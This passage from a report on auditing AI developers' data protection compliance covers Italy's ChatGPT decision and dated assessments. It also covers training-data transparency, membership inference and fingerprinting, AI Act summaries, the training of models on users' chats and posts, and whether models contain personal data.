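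At its hearing in April 2024, OpenAI made a more useful claim, that the privacy notice in force at launch had already named legitimate interests as the legal basis for improving the service. If so, the notice was a dated, public record of OpenAI's choice, although the Garante considered wording like "improving the service" too vague to cover training. The Garante examined only the version of 14 March 2023 and did not address the earlier one separately. Web archives keep dated copies of many public pages, so an auditor could try to check such a claim without the company's help.

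OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT's success was unexpected was weaker. The accountability principle would achieve little if a company could release a product first and start its assessments only once it had enough users. The Garante went further and treated OpenAI's account as proof of negligence, because the company had described its DPIA and LIA drafts as work it took on in light of ChatGPT's success.

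### Snap's revisions and Google's missing answer

The Garante used OpenAI's late DPIA only as evidence about the legal basis, and did not charge the company with breaching Article 35, the rule on DPIAs. Regulators in the UK and Ireland have made the risk assessment itself the subject of a case.

In the UK, the ICO's dispute with Snap concerned the quality of an existing risk assessment. The ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI before launching it, particularly to children aged 13 to 17. It closed the case after accepting a revised assessment.

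That was probably a good result for Snap's users, who got a more careful review of the risks. But a revised assessment shows what a company understood at the time of the revision, and an auditor who saw only the accepted version would get too favourable a picture of the launch. Auditors also need the earlier versions and a record of any product changes that resulted from each revision. If Snap had rewritten the document without changing My AI, the new version might have described the risks better without reducing them.

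Finextra reported that Ireland's PaLM 2 inquiry concerns an earlier stage, the development of the model itself. The DPC opened the inquiry about 16 months after Google released PaLM 2, and no decision is publicly known.

A decision could settle whether a developer must assess the risks before training a model or can wait until it has a product, which the ChatGPT case left unclear. Google already had an Irish subsidiary when it developed PaLM 2, so it would struggle to argue, as OpenAI did, that EU law applied only once Europeans discovered the service.

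The Data Protection Commission generally favours early assessment. Its September 2026 report defines a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as an assessment of "envisaged processing operations", meaning ones that a company is still planning.

### What a dated record can prove

A reliably dated record proves that someone had written those words by that day, but not that the reasoning was sound, that managers read it or that engineers acted on it. For example, a developer could have a reliably dated DPIA that promises to remove home addresses from the training data, but never have turned on the filter meant to remove them.

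A date's reliability depends on who controls it. Anyone can type a date on a cover page. The edit history of a shared document is harder to fake, but the company usually runs the system that stores it. The most reliable dates come from outsiders, such as a regulator that registers incoming letters or a web archive that copies a page. Emails and invoices from OpenAI's outside lawyers could have confirmed that work on the LIA began on 11 January 2023, although lawyers' communications are often confidential.

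An undated document must have been written by the day someone else received it. For OpenAI's LIA, that day was 20 November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch.

A safety auditor faces the same problem when a developer claims to have assessed a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it. The report the developer published on release day may not be the version its managers used when they approved the release. The auditor should ask for the version they used, the test results behind it and the record of the approval, and check that the tests were run on the model that was released.

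### Signs of backfilled paperwork

Backfilling means writing a record after the event and presenting it as if it were written at the time. The clearest sign is a detail the writer could not have known on the stated date. OpenAI introduced an age gate in April 2023, after the Garante ordered one, so a draft dated February that describes the gate as already in place would be suspicious, while the same description in the May version would be normal.

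A real assessment usually leaves behind comments, abandoned options, meeting invitations and emails. A single file with no history is a reason to ask more questions, though small companies sometimes lose their drafts. Comparing the text with the regulator's letters can also help date it. If a supposedly early assessment answers a later questionnaire point by point, someone probably wrote or reworked it after the questionnaire arrived.

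OpenAI's record is mixed on these tests. The company says it produced the first draft 34 days before the emergency order, which suggests that it did not start the work just to satisfy the Garante. The DPIA it handed over had the same date as the covering letter, so the company may well have finished it for that submission. That is not dishonest if the document gives both dates, as this one did. A late assessment labelled as late is more useful to an auditor than one with a convenient date and no history.

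Odd dates and numbers can also have innocent causes, and the Garante's own decision contains an example. It gives each letter's register number, and the numbers mostly rise with the dates, from 57229 on 4 April 2023 to 80945 on 19 May and 137422 on 6 October. But the letter of 20 November, which enclosed the undated LIA, is numbered 56039, which would place it between 30 March and 4 April. The letter answers questions the Garante sent in October, so someone almost certainly mistyped the number. An auditor who finds a mismatch like this in a company's files should ask for an explanation before alleging that anyone backdated a document.

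## Finding out what web data a model was trained on

A dated assessment can show why a company thought it could train on personal data, but not which data it used. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali had to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own answers to learn which data it had used. Those answers were fairly specific about where the text came from but much vaguer about what the company had removed.

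### What OpenAI told Italy

In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages in bulk and lets anyone download them. The rest was text that OpenAI had licensed or produced. In May OpenAI had also named users' chats and trainers' work as a source, but it used these later, during fine-tuning. OpenAI called Common Crawl the main source for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and added that Common Crawl had no part in preparing the data for training, so OpenAI made every decision about what to remove.

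The published decision gives no unit for the 99% figure. If the unit is pages, the remaining 1% could be a much larger share of the words, since one licensed book is as long as hundreds of web pages.

OpenAI said it had left out websites with large amounts of personal data, collected nothing from the dark web, and filtered out hate speech, adult content and spam. It also said it had not collected social media pages that require a login, and that this rule already applied to GPT-3.

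OpenAI did not claim to have removed all personal data. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needed it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. OpenAI was arguing that the data was necessary, not that excluding it was technically impossible. This matters legally because a company that relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis may use only the data it needs.

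The oddest answer was about deduplication. According to the Garante's account of the April 2024 hearing, OpenAI said this process makes the model learn only from information that appears several times on the web, so it is less likely to use data about ordinary people. Deduplication normally means deleting extra copies so that the model is trained on each text only once. That reduces memorisation, but it keeps a page that appears only once, such as a village football club's list of members. Keeping only repeated information would protect the club's members better, but would discard a lot of useful text. Perhaps OpenAI used both methods, or someone garbled the explanation, but anyone with access to the code could have found out in an afternoon.

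When the Garante asked about entity detection, OpenAI referred back to its description of safeguards. The published version is missing a passage where the description begins to cover filtering after training, so readers cannot tell whether that passage described a tool for finding names.

### What the Garante checked

The table sets each claim beside the support that the Garante mentions and a test that an outsider with access could have run.

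| OpenAI's claim | Support mentioned in the decision | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of source | The DPIA of May 2023 | Compare a list of datasets with the training logs |
| Over 99% of pre-training data from public sources | None | Count the tokens from each source |
| Sites that mainly collect personal data removed | OpenAI's own GPT-4 system card | Search the final dataset for sites on the blocklist |
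| No social media pages that require a login | None | Search the final dataset for such pages |
| Deduplication protects ordinary people | None | Read the code and compare the data before and after |
| Site owners can block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot | None | Look for GPTBot's visits in a site's server logs |

The decision records no test of any of these claims, and no inspection of training data, filter code or logs. The Garante cut several passages from the published version, so an inspection may have taken place, but this is unlikely because none of the published findings relies on one. The Garante names six documents from OpenAI's November reply: the undated LIA, a privacy notice and four papers about age checks.

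Even so, the Garante counted OpenAI's measures to limit personal data in training as a mitigating factor when it set the fine. In the same part of the decision, it reasoned that the training data had probably included sensitive information and potentially concerned the whole Italian population. Both judgements may well be right, but as far as the public record shows, the Garante had never seen the results of OpenAI's filters.

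### Sampling the data

An auditor who has the dataset can draw a random sample, run software that flags possible personal data, have people check the flags, and use the results to estimate the total for the whole dataset. The estimate's precision depends mainly on the sample size. If a random sample of *n* pages contains no passport numbers, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in *n* pages in the whole dataset contain one. In a dataset of 10 billion pages, up to 30,000 could still contain passport numbers even if a sample of a million pages contained none.

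No outsider is known to have found out what web data GPT-4 was trained on, but Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined the web data in an open dataset in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. The dataset, DataComp CommonPool, contains 12.8 billion captioned images, which its makers found through Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2014 to 2022. The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million images.

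A Microsoft tool called Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text inside 3.3 million images. Many of Presidio's detections were wrong, and it mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so the team used it only to find candidates and counted an item only after someone had looked at it. They confirmed credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, and 142 items that linked a person's full name to their religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. They estimated that at least 136,000 images in the whole dataset showed the CVs of people with a public online presence.

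Hong and colleagues also tested the face detector that CommonPool's makers had run over the images so that the download program would blur faces by default. Of the 142 items, 139 showed a face, and the detector had marked 119 of them. The researchers estimated that it had missed at least 100 million faces across the whole dataset. CommonPool's makers had reported that the detector found about 90% of faces in their own comparison, but even at that rate it would miss a very large number of faces in billions of images. When a developer says it filters out personal data, an auditor should ask how often the filter misses and how much data went through it.

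The makers of CommonPool also ran an experiment relevant to OpenAI's argument about need. They trained models on the images with and without blurred faces, and both versions performed about equally well on their benchmarks. Names may affect a language model's performance more than faces affect an image model's, but OpenAI could run a similar test by training two small models on the same text, one with names and one without.

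The numbers from CommonPool do not apply to GPT-4, which was trained on different data, mostly text. They are also minimum estimates, because the text analysis covered mainly English and the tools missed some personal data. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that simple filters could remove all sensitive information from a collection of web pages.

Random sampling rarely helps people find out whether a dataset includes their own data. If a woman appears on three pages out of 10 billion, a random sample of a million pages has a 0.03% chance of including any of them. Finding them requires searching the whole dataset, which is possible if the developer cooperates. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built searchable indexes of all the training data for OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published that data.

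### Fingerprints and proofs of training

A dataset can change between training and audit. CommonPool is a table of links, and by April 2025 more than a fifth of the links that Hong and colleagues tried no longer worked. A company may also have deleted or cleaned its files since the training run, for good or bad reasons.

Recorded fingerprints solve this problem with little effort. A program called a cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same one. On the day training starts, a developer could compute a fingerprint for every file in the dataset and give the list to a regulator. The list would reveal none of the text. Years later, an auditor with access to the files could compute the fingerprints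 again and check whether the company had handed over the same data. The Garante mentions no such list for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Matching fingerprints show that the files are unchanged, but not that the model learned from them and from nothing else. Some researchers want to close this gap with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights, which bind the developer to both much as fingerprints do, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data, such as how many pages contain a certain email address, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct.

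Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every step of training still takes far too much computation for large models, so they propose a more limited proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses passages of text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the developer commits first, it cannot adjust the model to suit the test. Producing a proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than half a second. Those times cover only some of the model's operations, and the proof does not establish which data the developer trained on.

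Other systems do link a model to its data, but they were built for fine-tuning, which is a smaller job than pre-training. *ZKPROV* (2025) presents a way to prove that a model was trained on a dataset that an authority had approved, and argues that the method would also work for training from scratch. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents another system for fine-tuning. A proof of fine-tuning does not cover pre-training, when a model takes in nearly all of its web text.

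A less elegant check needs no new cryptography. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, and the auditor reruns a few randomly chosen intervals to see whether training on the same data reproduces the next saved copy. This requires the data, the code and a lot of computing power, and the results will not match exactly because large-scale training is slightly random. It may still be the most realistic way for a safety auditor who already has inside access to confirm that a model was trained on a particular dataset.

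### Membership inference

Most outsiders have neither the dataset nor a proof. Membership inference tries to work out from the model alone whether a particular text was in its training set. Training makes the texts a model has seen slightly more probable to it, so the tester measures how well the model predicts the text in question. The usual measure is the average loss:

L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

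Here *x* is a text of *n* tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives each token. A low loss means that the model predicted the text well. The tester sets a threshold and classes any text with a loss below it as part of the training set. The test requires the model's token probabilities, which ordinary chatbot users do not see.

The weakness is that a model will predict some text well, such as a standard cookie notice, whether or not it was trained on that particular copy. A method called Zlib allows for this by comparing the loss with the text's size after ordinary file compression, since repetitive text is easy both to predict and to compress.

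Researchers usually report results as an AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random text from the training set above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

Many early results looked better than they were. In WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the training texts were Wikipedia material from before 2017 and the comparison texts were from after 2023, so a method could do well just by telling old text from new. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues reviewed the field in their 2025 paper *Membership inference attacks on LLMs are rushing nowhere (and how to fix it)*.

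Shi and colleagues built a fairer test by matching the two groups of texts on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. They also rejected any comparison text if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A simple program given only the texts, and not the model, then did no better than chance at telling the groups apart.

Under these conditions, the best of 18 methods reached an average AUC of only 0.68. Zlib, one of the simplest methods, was among the best, but it reached only 0.59 on pre-training text. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than ordinary web pages. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion weights but hardly improved further at 32 billion, so there is little reason to expect frontier models to be easy to test. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42, which is enough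 to make a useless method look excellent.

Testing whether a model trained on a text gives only weak evidence about one person's page. Suppose a test flags 30% of the texts a model trained on and 10% of those it did not, and the page had an even chance of being in the training data before the test. A positive result raises that chance to 75%, which justifies asking the company about the page but not fining it.

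Even the 10% in that example is hard to establish. To measure it, the tester needs either texts that resemble the page in every way except that the model never saw them, or a second model that differs only in not having seen the page. Neither normally exists. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr titled their 2024 paper *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*, and that conclusion seems right for ordinary web pages.

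Access to a model's internals may help. *AttenMIA* (2026) reports much better results using attention signals, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token while reading. Shi and colleagues did not assume internal access, so their benchmark does not show how well this method would do under the same controls. *FiMMIA* (2025) raises the concern that capable models can manipulate the probabilities these tests rely on. The method of Liang and colleagues would stop a company from reporting false probabilities or switching models, but it would not make the two groups of texts easier to separate.

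The approach works best when the tester plans ahead. A newspaper could write 1,000 random sentences, publish one chosen by lot and keep the other 999 secret. The secret sentences provide a comparison that an ordinary page lacks. If a later model wasn't trained on the published sentence, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would assign that sentence the highest probability. This method doesn't help with pages that companies collected years ago, and a filter may remove the sentence before training. Extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce a long and unusual passage word for word, can also be strong evidence, but models memorise only a small part of their training data.

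### The AI Act's public summary

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots, to publish some of this information even when no one is investigating them. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, on a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act's recitals call for a summary that is comprehensive but not technical, and that helps copyright holders and others enforce their rights, as an overview on Mondaq explains.

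The form asks which public datasets the provider used, whether it licensed data, which websites it crawled, what its crawlers were called, and whether it used data from users or text generated by other models. It also asks how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. For crawled data, the provider must list only the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, and smaller companies may list fewer. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline". Licensed data needs less detail, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the summary must appear on the provider's website no later than the model's release in the EU.

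Companies were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, after what it calls an exhaustive search. On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. That week the Commission also contacted developers that had not published a summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

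By 2 December, AIAL, a research group in Dublin that runs the website *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 summaries. It listed another 46 models that seemed to need one, though it calls that analysis preliminary. The group grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The best grades went to small and open projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

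AIAL explained some of its complaints in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), when it had found about half as many summaries. Most providers named Common Crawl but didn't say which of its dated releases they had used. None named the websites it had crawled, although the form calls for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters for illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used them on the model in question. OpenAI's answers to the Italian regulator were similarly vague, but the regulator could ask for more information.

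Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 appears in AIAL's lists. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began, according to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site.

### Why a summary cannot answer one person's question

Suppose a man in Turin wants to know whether a model was trained on a local news story about his bankruptcy. A summary may list Common Crawl as a source. If it also listed which releases the developer used, he could look up the story's URL in Common Crawl's public index to find out whether the page was in the raw data. Listing the releases would take the developer almost no effort.

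But the developer may have filtered the page out, removed it as a duplicate or used only part of the collection. A list of domains has the same limits, and a small local newspaper may not be among the top 10%. The story may also have reached the model through a licensed archive or another website that copied it. The developer wrote the summary itself, and it describes whole sources rather than the single page he is asking about.

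To answer reliably, the company or an auditor would have to search the final training files, ideally after checking them against fingerprints taken at the time of training. The search should cover the story's text as well as the man's name, because a match for "Marco Rossi" would not show which Marco Rossi the page was about.

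## Checking how users' conversations and posts are used for training

A company that trains on its own users' chats and posts can give an auditor better evidence than one that trains on web pages. Every message comes from an account, so the company can look up who wrote it, when, and whether that person has objected to training. Sorting the content is harder because so much of it is sensitive or about someone else.

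SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child’s Best Friend* cites a Dutch survey of about 1,100 people aged 16 to 34. Of those who used AI, 51% sometimes shared personal information with a chatbot, and 23% sometimes told it more than they told the person closest to them. SOMI, a Dutch non-profit, is challenging Snap over My AI, so it is not a neutral source, but the figures are not very surprising.

### The legitimate interests test

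In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) explained how the three-step legitimate interests test applies to AI models. A company must pass every step. The GDPR does not rank legitimate interests below consent or any other legal basis.

The company first has to identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. This is the easiest step, and the EDPB says that developing a chatbot to assist users may qualify. Authorities should still expect some detail, such as the type of model and what the company expects it to do.

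The second step is necessity. The training has to serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing. A company fails this step if a model trained without personal data would achieve it. The amount of data also matters, so a company that needs a million chats cannot justify using 100 million just because it has them.

The two-model comparison suggested for names in web text would also work here, with one small model trained on users' chats and the other on conversations written by paid volunteers. If the first model performed only slightly better, the result would be hard to interpret, because the GDPR does not say how large an improvement makes using the data necessary.

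In the third step, the company weighs its interest against the interests of the people whose data it uses. The EDPB wants authorities to consider how private the data is, how much there is, what could happen to people as a result, and whether they are children or customers. Financial and location data can weigh heavily even though the law does not class them as special category data. Benefits to users count in the company's favour. Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data* explains that authorities should also ask whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way.

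The right to object is especially important here because a company relying on legitimate interests never asks permission, so users who do not want it to train on their chats have to say so. The legal right is limited, because under Article 21 people must object on grounds relating to their own situation. An opt-out that anyone can use without giving a reason goes beyond this minimum, which should help the company in the third step.

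Users need to object before a company trains on their chats, because the company can delete a chat from a dataset in seconds but has no comparably simple way to remove the chat's influence from a trained model. Users therefore need clear notice well before training starts, and the company needs a system that removes objectors' data from the files its training program reads.

### Belgium's order on sensitive chats

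The Belgian privacy authority, the Autorité de protection des données, applied the test to chatbot conversations in a decision it published on 17 November 2026. The case concerned an app for creating personalised chatbots. The complainants argued that the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data to train and run the chatbots.

The authority separated ordinary conversations from sensitive ones and accepted that the company could train on the ordinary ones under legitimate interests. It found that the company had a legitimate interest in making its chatbots' answers more coherent and relevant, and that the training was necessary for this. It added that chatbot users can reasonably expect such training and that the company had several safeguards in place, though the authority's announcement does not list them.

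The company needed users' explicit consent for sensitive conversations but did not have it. The authority treated data as sensitive if it stated a person's health, sexual orientation or religious beliefs, or allowed someone to infer them. A message asking how long to fast before an evening meal during Ramadan could therefore be sensitive, even if the user never mentions a religion.

The company had also told users too little about both kinds of data. It updated its privacy policy on ordinary conversations during the case, so the order covers only the sensitive ones. The authority issued a reprimand and gave the company four months to correct both its training on sensitive conversations and what it tells users about that training. After that, the penalty is €1,000 a day for each breach, or about €730,000 a year for both. That amount would be significant for the developer of a small app but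 negligible for a frontier developer. The parties had 30 days to appeal.

The authority did not name the company, but the case resembles an earlier complaint. Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023), in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, asked the same authority to investigate Chai, a Californian app for building personalised chatbots. They wrote that Chai used people's conversations to refine its bots without mentioning this in its privacy policy. But other apps also let users build chatbots, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the company is Chai. If it is, the authority took more than three and a half years to reach its decision.

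In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte criticised regulators for concentrating on problems that companies can fix one at a time. He wanted them to make a full risk assessment a condition of offering such apps. The Belgian order, whichever company it addresses, does not impose that condition.

A company that trains on users' chats can ask for explicit consent and use only the chats of those who agree, try to remove the sensitive chats, or stop training on chats. Consent is the cleanest way to keep using chats, but users can't consent for other people they mention. A woman who writes about her sister's depression, for example, can't agree to the use of that information on her sister's behalf.

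### What a detector misses

Even an accurate detector can make many errors when it is used to remove sensitive chats. If a company has 10 million conversations, 5% of them sensitive, a detector that finds 95% of the sensitive ones and wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary ones would miss 25,000 sensitive conversations and wrongly flag 190,000 ordinary ones.

| Hypothetical conversations | Sensitive | Ordinary |
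|---|---|---|
| Collected | 500,000 | 9,500,000 |
| Removed by the detector | 475,000 | 190,000 |
| Left for training | 25,000 | 9,310,000 |

This company could truthfully say that over 99.7% of its training conversations were ordinary while still training on 25,000 sensitive conversations without consent. The Belgian authority did not mention an acceptable error rate in its announcement.

At a stricter setting that found 99% of the sensitive conversations, the detector would miss only 5,000, but it might also discard a million ordinary ones. The company has a commercial reason to prefer the looser setting, so an auditor should ask who chose the setting and what alternatives they considered.

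The average can also hide poor detection of some topics. Suppose 400,000 of the sensitive conversations are about health and the detector finds 99% of those, but only 79% of the other 100,000. The overall figure is still 95%, but the detector has missed 4,000 conversations about health and 21,000 about religion, sexual orientation and other sensitive topics.

Even when a detector catches 95% of personal details, heavy users are clearly at greater risk than others of having one missed. If the detector's errors are independent, someone who mentions an illness in 20 separate conversations has about a 64% chance that at least one mention gets through. The errors are probably not independent, since a detector that misses an unusual phrase once will tend to miss it again.

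### Measurements an auditor should request

Most of these measurements are cheap for a company that already has a detector:

- the number of conversations collected, the number removed under each rule and the number used in training
- the written definition of "sensitive", and how often two people applying it to the same conversation agree
- the share of sensitive conversations that the detector finds, for each category of data and each language
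- the share of ordinary conversations that it wrongly flags
- the results of a hand check on a random sample of the final training set
- the detector's version and settings, and the date the company turned it on
- the number of people who objected, and how many of their conversations remained in the final training set

The EDPB asks for similar details when a company claims that its model contains no personal data. Authorities should look for reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results.

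The detector's score has to come from a random sample of unfiltered conversations, labelled by people who cannot see the detector's results. If they check only the conversations it flagged, they won't find the ones it missed. At the hypothetical company, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 500 sensitive conversations. If the detector found 475 of them, its true detection rate would probably be between 93% and 97%, so it could have missed about 15,000 to 35,000 sensitive conversations in the whole collection.

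The auditor can check the result more directly by taking a second sample from the conversations left for training. About 27 out of 10,000 should be sensitive. If the auditor finds 200, either the detector works less well than the company said or the company did not run it on all the data.

These checks require someone to read private conversations. An auditor can reduce the intrusion by starting with invented conversations and chats from users who have agreed to take part. These can't fully replace a random sample of users' conversations, because volunteers probably have less to hide.

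### Who reads the chats

The contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI also rate the chatbot's replies, in work known inside the company as Project Lily. Constantin, citing a report by the news site 404 Media, wrote in September 2026 that the contractors do not see usernames. They can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live.

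OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter strips out personal information first. On the model's page, OpenAI warns that the filter can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. The warning doesn't include an error rate. An auditor could measure one by typing invented names and addresses into test accounts and counting how many reach the reviewers' screens. The test should include the memory summary, since a town and an unusual job may be enough to identify someone.

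Removing identifiers also doesn't remove sensitive data. If the filter deletes a man's name from a chat about his HIV treatment but OpenAI can still link the chat to his account, OpenAI still holds health data about an identifiable person. A good score for removing names therefore doesn't show that a company meets the Belgian standard.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication, but afterward pointed to a help page. Constantin connects this to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient cannot identify them. By that reasoning, OpenAI could not excuse a missing notice by proving that its contractors did not know whose chats they were reading.

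Human review is not unusual. Anthropic confirmed that it reviews chats from users who have switched the setting on, and said it first removes account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. For any of these companies, an auditor can compare the date of the notice with the date of the first reviewed chat.

### Meta's public posts

Meta's case concerned public posts. In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's DPC that it wanted to train its language model on the data of adult users in Europe. On 10 June it announced that training would start on 26 June. The DPC and the German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, among others, raised concerns, and Meta postponed the training, citing feedback from regulators.

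The DPC then asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models because it wanted a common European position. It had also intervened that year in training plans by Google and X, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report For 2024* (2025). After the EDPB adopted the opinion in December, Meta presented a revised plan. The DPC collected comments from other authorities and made further recommendations. Meta's safeguards now included a right to object and measures to de-identify the data before training.

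On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that training would now start on 27 May. It would use adults' public material from Facebook and Instagram, including comments, photos, videos and Marketplace reviews, as well as their conversations with its AI. Users had six weeks to object, until 26 May, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025).

Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May to stop Meta from training on users' posts. It argued that Meta had not proved that using the posts was necessary or proportionate, that Meta's safeguards would have too little effect in practice, and that the training would break the ban on using sensitive data. Meta answered that it needed users' data to adapt the model to regional customs, so no less intrusive method would work as well. It considered its safeguards strong enough to justify the training.

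The court refused on 23 May. After the summary examination that urgent proceedings allow, it held that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. It also rejected an argument under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services. In the court's view, Meta would put partly de-identified fragments from Facebook and Instagram into one unstructured dataset without linking any particular person's two accounts.

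The judges treated sensitive information that people post publicly about themselves as information they have chosen to make public, which is one of the exceptions to the ban. They reasoned that the average user must know that anyone can see such posts and find them through search engines, according to Heise's *Cologne ruling*. For sensitive information about other people, the judges assumed that the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks for its removal. They were not entirely sure about this, and their doubt seems justified, because someone whose cancer is mentioned in a cousin's post may never learn that the post exists or that Meta has trained on it.

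The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the Cologne ruling convincing. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a different view of the training and, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, had begun urgent proceedings to keep Germans' data out of it for at least three months. Meta went ahead with the training in May. The Cologne judgment is final, but the court did not rule on training with people's Meta AI conversations because the consumer association had limited its claim to posts.

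Training on users' conversations is harder to defend than training on public posts, because a user who confides in a chatbot has not made anything public. Rijo (2026) reports in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* that judges in Cologne applied the sensitive-data rule to conversations with Snapchat's My AI in September 2026. That case was about advertising, but the Belgian data protection authority took a similar view of training.

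A court that rules 11 days after an application has little chance to test whether a safeguard works. The DPC came closer to an audit when it told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether its measures were effective and appropriate. A useful report would give the number of objections and the error rate of the de-identification software. It would also address noyb's claim, in a 2024 complaint, that Meta had said it could neither reliably separate sensitive data from other data nor undo the training afterwards.

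Meta's two main safeguards also make each other harder to check. To confirm that objectors' posts are gone, an auditor would compare the list of objectors with the accounts in the training set, but after de-identification the training set may no longer show which account a post came from. The company should therefore run the comparison just before it removes the identifiers, either with the auditor present or with a log the auditor can inspect later. It should then fingerprint the resulting files.

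The Irish Data Protection Commission's (DPC) talks with LinkedIn followed a similar course. LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it planned to train on members' data. It later narrowed the plan, added safeguards for minors and offered an opt-out. LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025) stresses that the DPC gave no regulatory approval and would keep monitoring the company. If a developer tells an auditor that a regulator has reviewed its training, the auditor should ask for the regulator's recommendations and proof that the developer followed them.

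### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that the European Commission has proposed simplifying several digital laws, including the GDPR. The proposal, published in November 2025, would state expressly that developers may rely on legitimate interests for AI training. They would still have to pass the balancing test, and they would have to give people an unconditional right to object.

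The Commission also proposed a narrow exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set after the developer has taken steps to keep it out. The developer would have to remove any sensitive data it found. If removal required disproportionate effort, the developer would have to stop the data from appearing in the model's answers or reaching other people.

This exception could cover the 25,000 conversations in the hypothetical example, but the company would still need the same measurements to prove that it had seriously tried to remove them. The exception would be less useful to a companion app whose users talk mainly about their health and relationships, since sensitive data is a large part of what the company collects. In its November 2026 announcement, the Belgian authority still insisted on explicit consent and mentioned no exception for data that a filter misses. An auditor should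 check which version of the GDPR applied on the day training began.

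## Testing whether a trained model contains personal data

A company could delete every web page and chat it used for training and still have the model. If the model contains personal data, the GDPR covers storing the model and passing it on, and people may be able to demand changes to it. If it doesn't, they can complain only about the training and what the chatbot writes. European regulators have disagreed about whether models contain personal data, and since 2021 researchers have built tests that answer part of the question.

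### The argument that models store no personal data

At its hearing in April 2024, OpenAI told the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali that ChatGPT's model was not a database. The company described it as strings of numbers and codes that tend to link each word to the most probable next one. It added that personal data should count as "dematerialised" (*smaterializzato*) once OpenAI had turned it into tokens for training.

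Three months later, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) made a legal argument for much the same view. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) uses the name Mia Müller as an example. A typical tokeniser splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training makes "ller" a likely successor to "Mü". The authority reasoned that this link reflects a pattern in German and contains no information about a particular Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice had treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each points to a particular person or to something that person owns, which a fragment like "ller" does not do.

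The authority also rejected a comparison with encryption. A key restores an encrypted text completely, but no key restores a model's training data.

It acknowledged that researchers had extracted training text from models, but gave several reasons for discounting this evidence. A model can produce text that matches its training data by coincidence. Checking for a match requires the training data, which companies rarely publish. The law counts only means of identification that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort, and extraction usually takes expertise and time. Deliberately bypassing a company's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany.

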